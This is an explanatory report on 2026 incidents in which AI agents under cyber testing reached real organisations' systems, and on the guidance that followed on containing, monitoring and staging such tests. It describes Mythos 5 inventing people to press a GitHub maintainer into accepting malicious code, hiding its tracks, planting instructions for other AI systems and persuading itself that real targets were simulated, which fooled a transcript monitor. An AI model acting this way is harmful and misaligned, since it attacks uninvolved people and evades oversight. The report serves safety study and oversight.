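In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test. A good deal of evidence supports this view. None of the models had to break through any isolation to get online, and Anthropic had told all of them something false about where they were. In two of the four incidents the assigned target had stopped working, and one model repeatedly tried to quit. Anthropic found no sign that any model had pursued goals of its own, worked with other agents or hidden what it had done. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a permitted way to abandon a broken task, the model always used it within four turns of finding its target gone.

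Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is probably true, but it doesn't show whether the model was confused or badly behaved, because isolation would have protected outsiders in either case.

The false prompt only partly explains what Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 did. Opus 4.7 recognised that a system was real and carried on, and Mythos 5 mostly kept going in the reruns even when the signs that a system was real were hard to miss. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the British AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

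By 31 August, Anthropic no longer regarded the incidents as operational issues alone. On 9 September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It is still uncertain whether Mythos 5 privately recognised that its targets were real. Tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity gave some hints that it did, but Anthropic considers those hints weak.

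The original claim is a sound account of how the models reached strangers' systems. It is a much less convincing account of what they did there, and it would be a poor guide to how they might behave in a test that needs internet access. The two kinds of failure can also make each other worse. Anthropic checked whether one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed.

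### One supplier and the conditions for restarting

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reported that Irregular built the tests in all four incidents. The January model had reached the internet by the same route that the research model used months later, and neither company noticed in between. Developers that build their own sandboxes can also make mistakes, as OpenAI did, but a supplier's mistake can affect every customer that runs models in the same environment. Anthropic urged other AI companies to review their own tests and said that suppliers' systems need the same hardening and monitoring as its own.

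Irregular has given little public explanation. Its spokesperson told Axios that the company was still conducting its own investigation and appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). Anthropic conducted its review with Irregular and says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This may help two companies that want to keep working together, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell which company failed to do what. Axios had to correct its story to make clear that the models had not "escaped".

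The affected organisations also depended on Anthropic to look for the intrusions and report them. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the hijackings until Reuters made them public.

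Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review began. It soon restarted the internal tests, and had restarted the external ones by 31 August. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but in that work it had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran.

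Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Tests should run without internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before each test. Evaluators should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without an internet connection. Prompts should state which systems are in scope and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than telling the model it has no access. A monitor should follow each run and end it if the model goes beyond these limits.

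These practices address much of what went wrong. Another of them, confirming in advance that a task has a solution, would not have caught the problem for the research model or the early Opus 4.6, because both lost their targets during the run, after any such check. A working way to give up, like the one Anthropic tried in its reruns, looks more useful in such cases.

### More access and more dependence

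The case for giving outside evaluators more access predates these disclosures. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with little access miss dangerous abilities and sometimes overstate them. For example, outside evaluators had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most models under the European Union's code of practice.

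The paper sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model queries and read its answers. Grey-box access adds custom training and a partial view of the model's internal numbers. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and alter the model's internal workings. Deeper access could expose trade secrets and increase the risk of theft and misuse. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures such as temporary accounts, records of who opened what, and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers.

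Those measures mostly protect the developer from its evaluator. They would have done little to protect the organisations whose systems Claude entered, because a model can act through an evaluator's machines while its weights stay with the developer. The depth of an evaluator's access also does not correspond to the danger to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues class the use of a model with its filters off as black-box access, the shallowest kind, and Irregular's tests needed little more than that. A researcher who studies a model's internal workings may pose less risk to outsiders than one who lets it run as an agent for 10 to 34 hours, as happened in these tests.

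The incidents also support part of the argument for access. Anthropic found the January intrusion while gathering transcripts to show METR, which suggests that preparing for an outside reader can expose gaps in a company's own review. Reading transcripts doesn't put third parties at risk from the model, but it makes the reader a more attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. An initial scan of METR's own tests found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

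METR agreed in September to investigate the four incidents. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic was giving METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees, which raised questions about how independent their oversight would be.

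METR has since published two assessments of Anthropic, but neither is the review of the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much deeper access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

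Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That argument would be harder to apply to an account of who left Irregular's tests connected to the internet.

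## The UK AI Security Institute's test with open internet access

In late July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's models had reached the internet because of a mistake. Some of the agents in AISI's test used their access to deceive and attack real people who had no connection with the test.

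### Why the institute left the internet open

AISI wanted to know how much a model could help a capable attacker who had internet access and had bypassed the developer's safeguards. It therefore gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block requests for help with hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) adds that the agents also needed internet access to download tools, and describes both choices as common practice in frontier testing.

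Each agent ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the institute's other systems but did little to protect anyone else's. Willison was surprised that there was no network sandboxing, and thought the attacks were to be expected given the set-up. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could presumably have restricted what these agents could reach.

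The agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. Their instructions did not explicitly say what they must not do on the internet, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, which quotes the institute's technical report. The instructions also did not rule out social engineering, manipulating people into giving access or approval. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such limits spelled out.

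In a number of runs, the prompt also contained an error that made the task appear unsolvable within the intended scope. Like the unsolved tasks in OpenAI's benchmark, this gave a persistent agent a reason to look elsewhere for a solution. The error can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went outside that scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admits that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved. On 21 July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed the same day that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Both were reasons to reconsider, and they came four days before the unsanctioned activity in AISI's own test began.

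### Ten runs and 19 actions

The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 runs between them, and in 10 of those runs AISI counted 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's scope. Nine of the 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
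|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

A single run accounted for seven of the 19 actions, according to Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, then invented several people to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. The maintainer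 refused the code.

Mythos 5 also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent signed off in Danish when writing to a Danish-speaking maintainer. Mythos 5 also tried to plant hidden instructions for other automated systems to pick up and follow. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. Sol's two actions came from a single run. OpenAI says Sol's server held attack code on the public internet but that the set-up did not work.

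AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect. None of the nine Mythos 5 runs captured the protected data, which Schneier on Security attributes to alert people, platform defences and agents running out of budget. One member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. The institute concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. It still calls the test "a controlled evaluation", which is hard to accept when the controls that worked were mostly precautions taken by people outside the institute.

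### An alert on the fourth day

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal on GitHub. The institute ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, whereas OpenAI's responders had taken more than five and a half hours on 19 July to begin stopping its runs. Later on 28 July, according to Out-Law, AISI disabled all users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

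The alert came partly by luck. AISI had no monitor designed to follow the test as it ran, but a general security monitor detected the agent using Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions. By then, the unsanctioned activity had been going on for about three days. It might have continued for longer if the agent had deceived the same maintainer over an ordinary connection.

The main criticism in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* comes from Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, who said that the summer's incidents had different causes but that nobody was watching in any of them: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been in place from the start. Martin's criticism holds even if one accepts AISI's reasons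 for giving internet access, because monitoring would not have spoiled the measurement.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected to describing the agents as rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. That fairly describes the assignment, but models given the same assignment behaved very differently. When Anthropic replayed the GitHub run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13% (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

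AISI's researchers ran their own replays, in which they edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 received, adding that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), this did not lower the model's rate of attack. The added text did not forbid the attacks, so the result doesn't show whether a plain ban in the original instructions would have worked.

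### Comparing the incident rates

Ten of the institute's 122 runs is a rate of about 8%. Anthropic's July review found that a model had entered a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. On the face of it, the institute's rate was about 1,900 times higher.

Even the lower rate becomes important when a developer runs tests by the thousand. Suppose that each run has the same chance *p* of causing an incident and that the runs are independent of one another. One run then passes without an incident with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* runs do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one incident is

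1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 in 23,500, the chance of at least one incident is about 4% in 1,000 runs, 35% in 10,000 and 99% in 100,000. At the institute's rate, an incident is more likely than not within nine runs.

The runs in both sets were not independent, however, partly because a fault in a test set-up recurs in every run that uses it. Some of AISI's agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, and the same error in the prompt affected several runs. Four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company.

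Suppose, for illustration, that one set-up in ten is faulty, that 80% of runs in a faulty set-up cause an incident, and that runs in a sound one never do. The average rate is 8%, and for ten independent runs the formula gives a 57% chance of at least one incident. But if all ten runs use the same set-up, the chance is only about 10%, because an incident can happen only if that set-up is faulty. If it is, about eight of the ten runs will cause incidents. So many runs without an incident in one set-up are weak evidence about the next set-up, and an evaluator who finds one bad run should expect to find more like it.

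The two rates also measure different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into an organisation's systems, whereas AISI counted any out-of-scope action on the live internet, including failed attempts. AISI reported no break-in at an outside organisation, so its rate might be zero by Anthropic's criterion. All of AISI's runs took place on two cyber ranges, with the internet deliberately left open. Anthropic reviewed a much larger set of runs in which a model could have got online, and in many of those the model may have had no reason to try. Anthropic also missed the January incident in its review, so its count may be too low.

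Comparing models within AISI's test is more reasonable, but the conditions still varied. Only some runs had the faulty prompt, and agents that started later could find what others had left on GitHub. The five models with no incidents averaged about nine runs each, and a model with a true rate of 8% would have no incidents in nine independent runs nearly half the time. Mythos 5 looks worse than the rest, especially given Anthropic's replays, but how much worse is uncertain because its rate depends heavily on the starting point. It overstepped in 21% of its complete runs but began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays that all started from the same moment.

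### The pause and the rebuilt tests

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response to the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute had completed a first phase of security work with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluations that week. The institute had made the three changes it promised in August.

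The first change was to internet access, which agents had previously been given by default. AISI said it would build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges and require teams to justify giving agents access. These measures would probably have prevented most of the July actions, because an agent that needs to download tools doesn't need to post on GitHub. But agents can still get out through a narrow connection, as OpenAI's agents did through a service for fetching software.

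AISI also promised real-time monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions. The third change was to the design of the tests and their environments. Evaluators are to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its assigned scope, limit what it could do if it tried, and check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved in the intended way. The last check directly addresses the faulty prompts.

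The institute does not claim to have removed the risk. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing, but not all, and it said that work remained. A few days earlier it had warned that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replications of the incident in which Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning may accept the same excuse, as one of Anthropic's did.

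On 23 October AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". That is a demanding standard, and configuration errors still happen. In a later test, published on 1 December, a misconfigured router let OpenAI's models pass off their traffic as coming from inside the simulated network and skip a stage of the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) mentions no effect on outsiders. The error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, which distorted the result.

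### Testing the same behaviour in simulation

Shortly before most testing resumed, AISI published a study of unsanctioned attacks that used a simulation, so no real people were exposed to them. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with its cyber classifiers off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented people to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, much as Mythos 5 had tried to do on the real GitHub.

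A simulation also lets researchers change one condition and run the test again. AISI tried clearer instructions that limited the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. Each repetition would have put strangers at risk if the connection had been live.

The 29.2% figure describes Astra's behaviour in the simulation and doesn't estimate how often it would attack someone in ordinary use. The simulation had no internet connection, and Astra began from a summary of earlier failed attempts, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains, so the legitimate routes already looked closed. The simulated reviewer also approved the malicious code, whereas the real maintainer in July had refused. A completion rate therefore depends partly on how easy the researchers have made it to deceive the simulated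 people.

The use of automated replies may also have raised the rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor could have said no. How often Astra attacks after a refusal would be useful to know, because a model that asks and obeys the answer is much easier to contain than one that never asks.

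OpenAI ranks the two models the other way round. Its safety documentation for Astra describes the new model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and mentions a simulation that drew on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Both findings could be right, because a model may keep to its limits more reliably in everyday programming and still be more likely to break them in a hacking challenge after every permitted approach has failed.

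AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results. A model that notices it is in a simulation may attack because nobody can get hurt, but might behave well on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, since Mythos 5 could persuade itself that real people were simulated. In the replications, it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model's belief that it is in a simulation doesn't protect outsiders if the model holds that belief whether or not it is true.

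Simulation can test skill more directly, but it takes time to build. The range in the December test, called Zero Energy, represented the network of a fictional research company and took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". But the range had no human defenders, so it could not show whether the models would get past an alert security team.

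Simulations also depend on what researchers already know to look for. The Astra study drew on earlier incidents, and AISI called information about such incidents valuable for assessing how models behave. Some of that information came from tests that had reached real people. AISI acknowledged that a full assessment would also have to find failures no earlier model had shown, and said nobody yet knew how to do this reliably.

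## Official guidance on containing and staging AI tests

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each changed how they ran their own tests. The American and Australian governments also published voluntary guidance for other organisations. The American document, published on 16 October 2026, deals mostly with handling incidents, and the Australian one, published on 12 November, mostly with building a test environment that agents can't easily leave. Both cover how to run a test safely, but not whether a developer has to run one.

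### The American practices

Three federal agencies wrote the American document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. They are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. A recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the new term in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

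The agencies' guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision, according to The National Law Review. CISA, quoted by The Vanguard USA, said it applies particularly to unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", which closely matches the tests at OpenAI and AISI. The guidance also covers training, when OpenAI's first warning signs appeared.

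Two of the ten practices concern preparation. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, discard computing infrastructure after one use, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. They should design these controls expecting agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They should also assess the risk before a run and start only if senior leaders are satisfied with it.

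The next four practices cover detection and response. Operators should monitor the model, the software that runs the test, the host machine and the network. They should keep the monitors and logs out of the agent's reach, and have people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses. If something goes wrong, operators should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence. The next practice covers recovery, and the last three cover informing affected parties, the government and the public.

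Following the document is voluntary, and the agencies state that it is not legal or compliance guidance. But the National Law Review expects it to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer took reasonable care. Its weakest point is probably the decision to start a test, because leaders under pressure to release a model may be too easily satisfied with the evidence. The agencies recommend working with independent auditors, which would help if the auditors see that evidence before the test begins.

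### Control incidents and near-misses

The American agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but they must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

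In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both, but one that makes a payment or moves a machine without authorisation may cause only a control incident.

An event can qualify as a control incident without harming anyone. By 27 June, OpenAI's agents were using the package service to get into the research network, which would probably count even though no outsider had yet been affected. The failed attempt to get online on 8 May looks more like a near-miss. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher threshold for loss of control, which it ties to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

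"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The agencies treat an action as instructed if the agent was obeying a command that someone hid in, for example, a web page (prompt injection), or if someone had deliberately tampered with the model to make it misbehave (a backdoor). In both cases investigators need to look for an attacker. If the action was uninstructed, they need to find out why the agent departed from its task and why the controls didn't stop it.

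The word is especially useful in a cyber test, where the agent is told to attack something. Its instructions cover breaking into the practice network but not into a stranger's server. Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify, because its prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. But the definition includes implicit limits, and the agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness caused by human error. So the open internet connection in Irregular's tests would not stop those events from being control incidents.

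The definition is less clear when one agent instructs another. At OpenAI, an agent that had hesitated went ahead after another agent told it to. If the agent that gave the instruction counts as an adversarial source, the hesitant agent's action was instructed. The attack as a whole would still qualify, since the definition covers groups of agents and no person had told the group to attack Hugging Face.

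Near-misses matter because they are much more common than known harm. In September, ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a digest from an Australian policy institute, summarised reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic actions by models. Most were not known to have hurt anyone. The American agencies ask developers to voluntarily share information about near-misses, including an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but a company that does so may be providing evidence against itself. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says that an Australian government review of an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into a government health website recommended exploring legal protections for such reports.

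### The Australian guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Its annual threat report in October listed model testing among the sources of new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The ASD published its guidance on tests about two weeks later.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise cyber tests and answer for their risks, such as chief information security officers. It covers tests of a model's cyber capabilities and of agents that an organisation wants to use in its own cyber defence, so it applies to a bank trying out a purchased agent as well as to a frontier developer. It concentrates on higher-risk tests, where an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where the tester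 has reduced the model's safeguards.

ASD lists four key actions for testers. They should work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. They should limit those permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. They should test their emergency shutdown and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. They should also fix vulnerabilities and use lessons from earlier incidents to improve later tests. ASD also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's experiments with Astra support this warning, because clearer instructions didn't entirely stop Astra's attacks.

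The Australian guidance focuses on cyber tests and doesn't cover biological tests or agents in everyday operation. None of its four key actions involves telling outsiders that an agent has entered their systems. The American practices give more guidance on what to do after an incident, especially on evidence and notification. Both documents recommend tight limits on access, which is unsurprising because the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA and CISA had written *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) together earlier in the year, with agencies from Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The new Australian guidance is designed to complement that document.

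Australia may soon have binding rules as well as advice. On 10 November, two days before ASD's publication, the government announced plans to impose duties on frontier AI companies, backed by significant penalties. According to Piper Alderman, companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. The security requirement could govern how companies run tests, depending on its wording. The government has not yet published a draft law or said which models it would cover.

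### Help for outside victims

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga argues that NIST's document was written for the wrong audience. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action during training or evaluation between July and October, but the executive's own tally of company reports and documented instances suggests more than 80. The executive also says that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the document was not mainly intended for them.

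The criticism is partly unfair, because the agencies do tell developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' investigators. But this help depends on the developer noticing the incident, and it can come too late. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, which would leave six days to save the earliest records. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, by which time logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted.

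Under the American practices, a developer should revoke stolen credentials that it controls, but only the victim can cancel logins to its own systems. The definition of a control incident also does little to help a victim, who must repair the same damage whether or not somebody tricked the agent.

A TechRadar contributor makes ten recommendations, several of which would help only companies that run agents themselves. For example, an inventory of its own agents would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it belonged to OpenAI. An organisation that has never used an agent would benefit more from keeping independent logs for longer and giving developers an easy way to contact it.

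NIST plans further work that could fill some of these gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update its general incident-response guide, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions by AI. Participants in a NIST workshop in May wanted more detail in contracts about who must report an incident, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such terms can help a customer or supplier, but the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive on GitHub had no contract with AISI.

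### A cyber test from plan to restart

Staged testing starts an agent with little access and adds more only after a review. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes similarly match their containment to the hazard. The official advice on staging is mostly about deployment. In July, for example, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. Neither of the autumn documents sets out a complete sequence for a test, so the example here combines their recommendations and adds some practical details.

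Suppose a developer wants to test whether a new agent, with its usual filters off, can break into a company's network. The test team writes down the question it wants to answer, the systems the agent may attack and the ways the agent might misuse its access. The team also checks that the task can be solved and gives the agent a way to abandon it. Senior leaders then decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under the American practices, one assessment can cover many runs, which is sensible when the runs are nearly identical, but the developer should repeat the assessment if the model, the tools or the network changes.

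The team also has to show that it can stop the test. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and stopped all activity. The drill should involve agents working together, since testing agents one at a time can miss what a group can do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises that, besides ending an agent's own processes, an emergency stop may need to restrict network access and cut the agents' links to the infrastructure running their models, as Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* reports.

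The agent first attacks a practice network in an offline simulation, with no outside connection. The senior leaders have approved this stage, and the test manager starts each run within the terms of that approval. Before the first run, the team checks the isolation directly and confirms that the monitors work and that the agent can't interfere with them. The team also places canaries, which are decoys that an agent staying within bounds should never touch.

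A run stops if the agent leaves its assigned scope, touches a canary or tampers with a monitor, or if a monitor fails. The shutdown should be automatic where possible, and any operator on duty should be able to order it without asking a senior leader. Starting a risky test should require more authority than stopping it. Before resuming, the team must explain what happened, repair the fault and show that the controls work again.

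**Limited access.** Suppose the offline results leave one question open because the agent needs an online software tool that the team can't copy into the simulation. Connecting the agent changes the risk, so the senior leaders have to decide again. First, an outside evaluator reads the offline records to see how often the agent tried to exceed its scope. If the leaders then agree, the agent gets access to that one service through a monitored gateway, with short-lived credentials.

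The team attacks the gateway before the agent can use it. This check deserves particular care because OpenAI's agents got out through a service that was supposed to give them only software packages. The American agencies advise using AI systems for such attacks only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. At this stage, any attempt to reach another destination or any use of a credential the team didn't issue stops the run.

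On the second day, the agent finds a stray password and uses it to enter one of the developer's servers, which was not among its targets. No outsider is affected, but this is still a control incident. The system ends the run and pauses similar agents. Staff save the model, the test environment and the logs before they rebuild anything, because an AI system may behave differently the next time, which could make the incident hard to reproduce. They then cancel the exposed credentials and check whether other agents did the same thing. People verify the main facts with help from a model outside the agent's family. If the server had belonged to another company, the American practices would also have required the developer to contact that company.

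After an incident, senior leaders decide whether to resume testing, and they record the risk that remains. They should first see evidence that the team has rebuilt the environment from clean copies and that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown all work. The team also replays the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it.

A successful replay shows only that the controls catch the old route. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about in early July, and its agents were back online within about a day of the restart. The team should also attack the rebuilt environment in new ways, and would be wise to run the agent offline again before restoring the connection. If the incident had happened during training, a careless correction could also have reinforced the bad behaviour or taught the model to make it less visible. The American agencies ask for recovery procedures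 that avoid both outcomes.

Live internet access is the last stage, and many tests would never need to reach it. It is justified only if answering the remaining question is worth exposing strangers to some risk. AISI now makes its teams justify such access. The senior leaders and the outside evaluator review the earlier stages, and the team checks that it can watch and block actions as they happen. The run stops if there is contact with any person or system outside the agreed scope, or a credible complaint from outside the company. Before resuming, the developer must notify anyone affected and repeat the checks from the earlier restart.

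The developer should keep a record of each run's exact configuration and who approved it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a test can have the right scope but the wrong environment. If an evaluator discovers a fault three months later, a client needs to know which runs the fault affected. According to the same article, Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario.

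### Limited access and safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI applied a similar principle in July 2026, when it restored limited internal access to a long-horizon model, which is designed to work on a task for a long time. Limited access lets a developer learn from real use while exposing fewer people and systems. Limited access works as a stage of testing only if someone reviews the results before widening access and can withdraw that access later.

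In September OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs could continue. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Engineers have long used them for hazardous installations such as nuclear plants. Unlike a checklist, a safety case requires the developer to explain why its precautions are enough. For example, the developer has to show that a monitor would catch a dangerous action in time for somebody to stop it, not just confirm that the monitor is running.

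In a safety case for a training run, a developer might claim that the agents are very unlikely to harm outsiders. The developer could support this with three narrower claims: that the agents have no usable route to the internet, that monitors would detect an attempt to find one, and that staff could stop the run before the attempt succeeded. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of attacks on the training environment or timed shutdown drills. If an agent gets online, as one did on 20 September, the first claim is false and the developer has to reconsider the whole argument.

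The argument can also go wrong if its parts depend on one another. Suppose the isolation fails in 1% of runs and the monitor fails in 5%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.05% of runs. But if whatever breaks the isolation always disables the monitor too, both fail in 1% of runs, and a safety case that multiplied the two rates would understate the risk of both failing by a factor of 20.

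Requiring a case for continuing a run, as well as for starting it, makes sense because the model changes during training. A sandbox that contained an early version may not contain a later one. The proposal's main weakness is that a company could both write the case and decide whether to accept it, which is why an outside reader is valuable. Before METR and Redwood found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring, a claim that staff were watching every run could have looked well supported.

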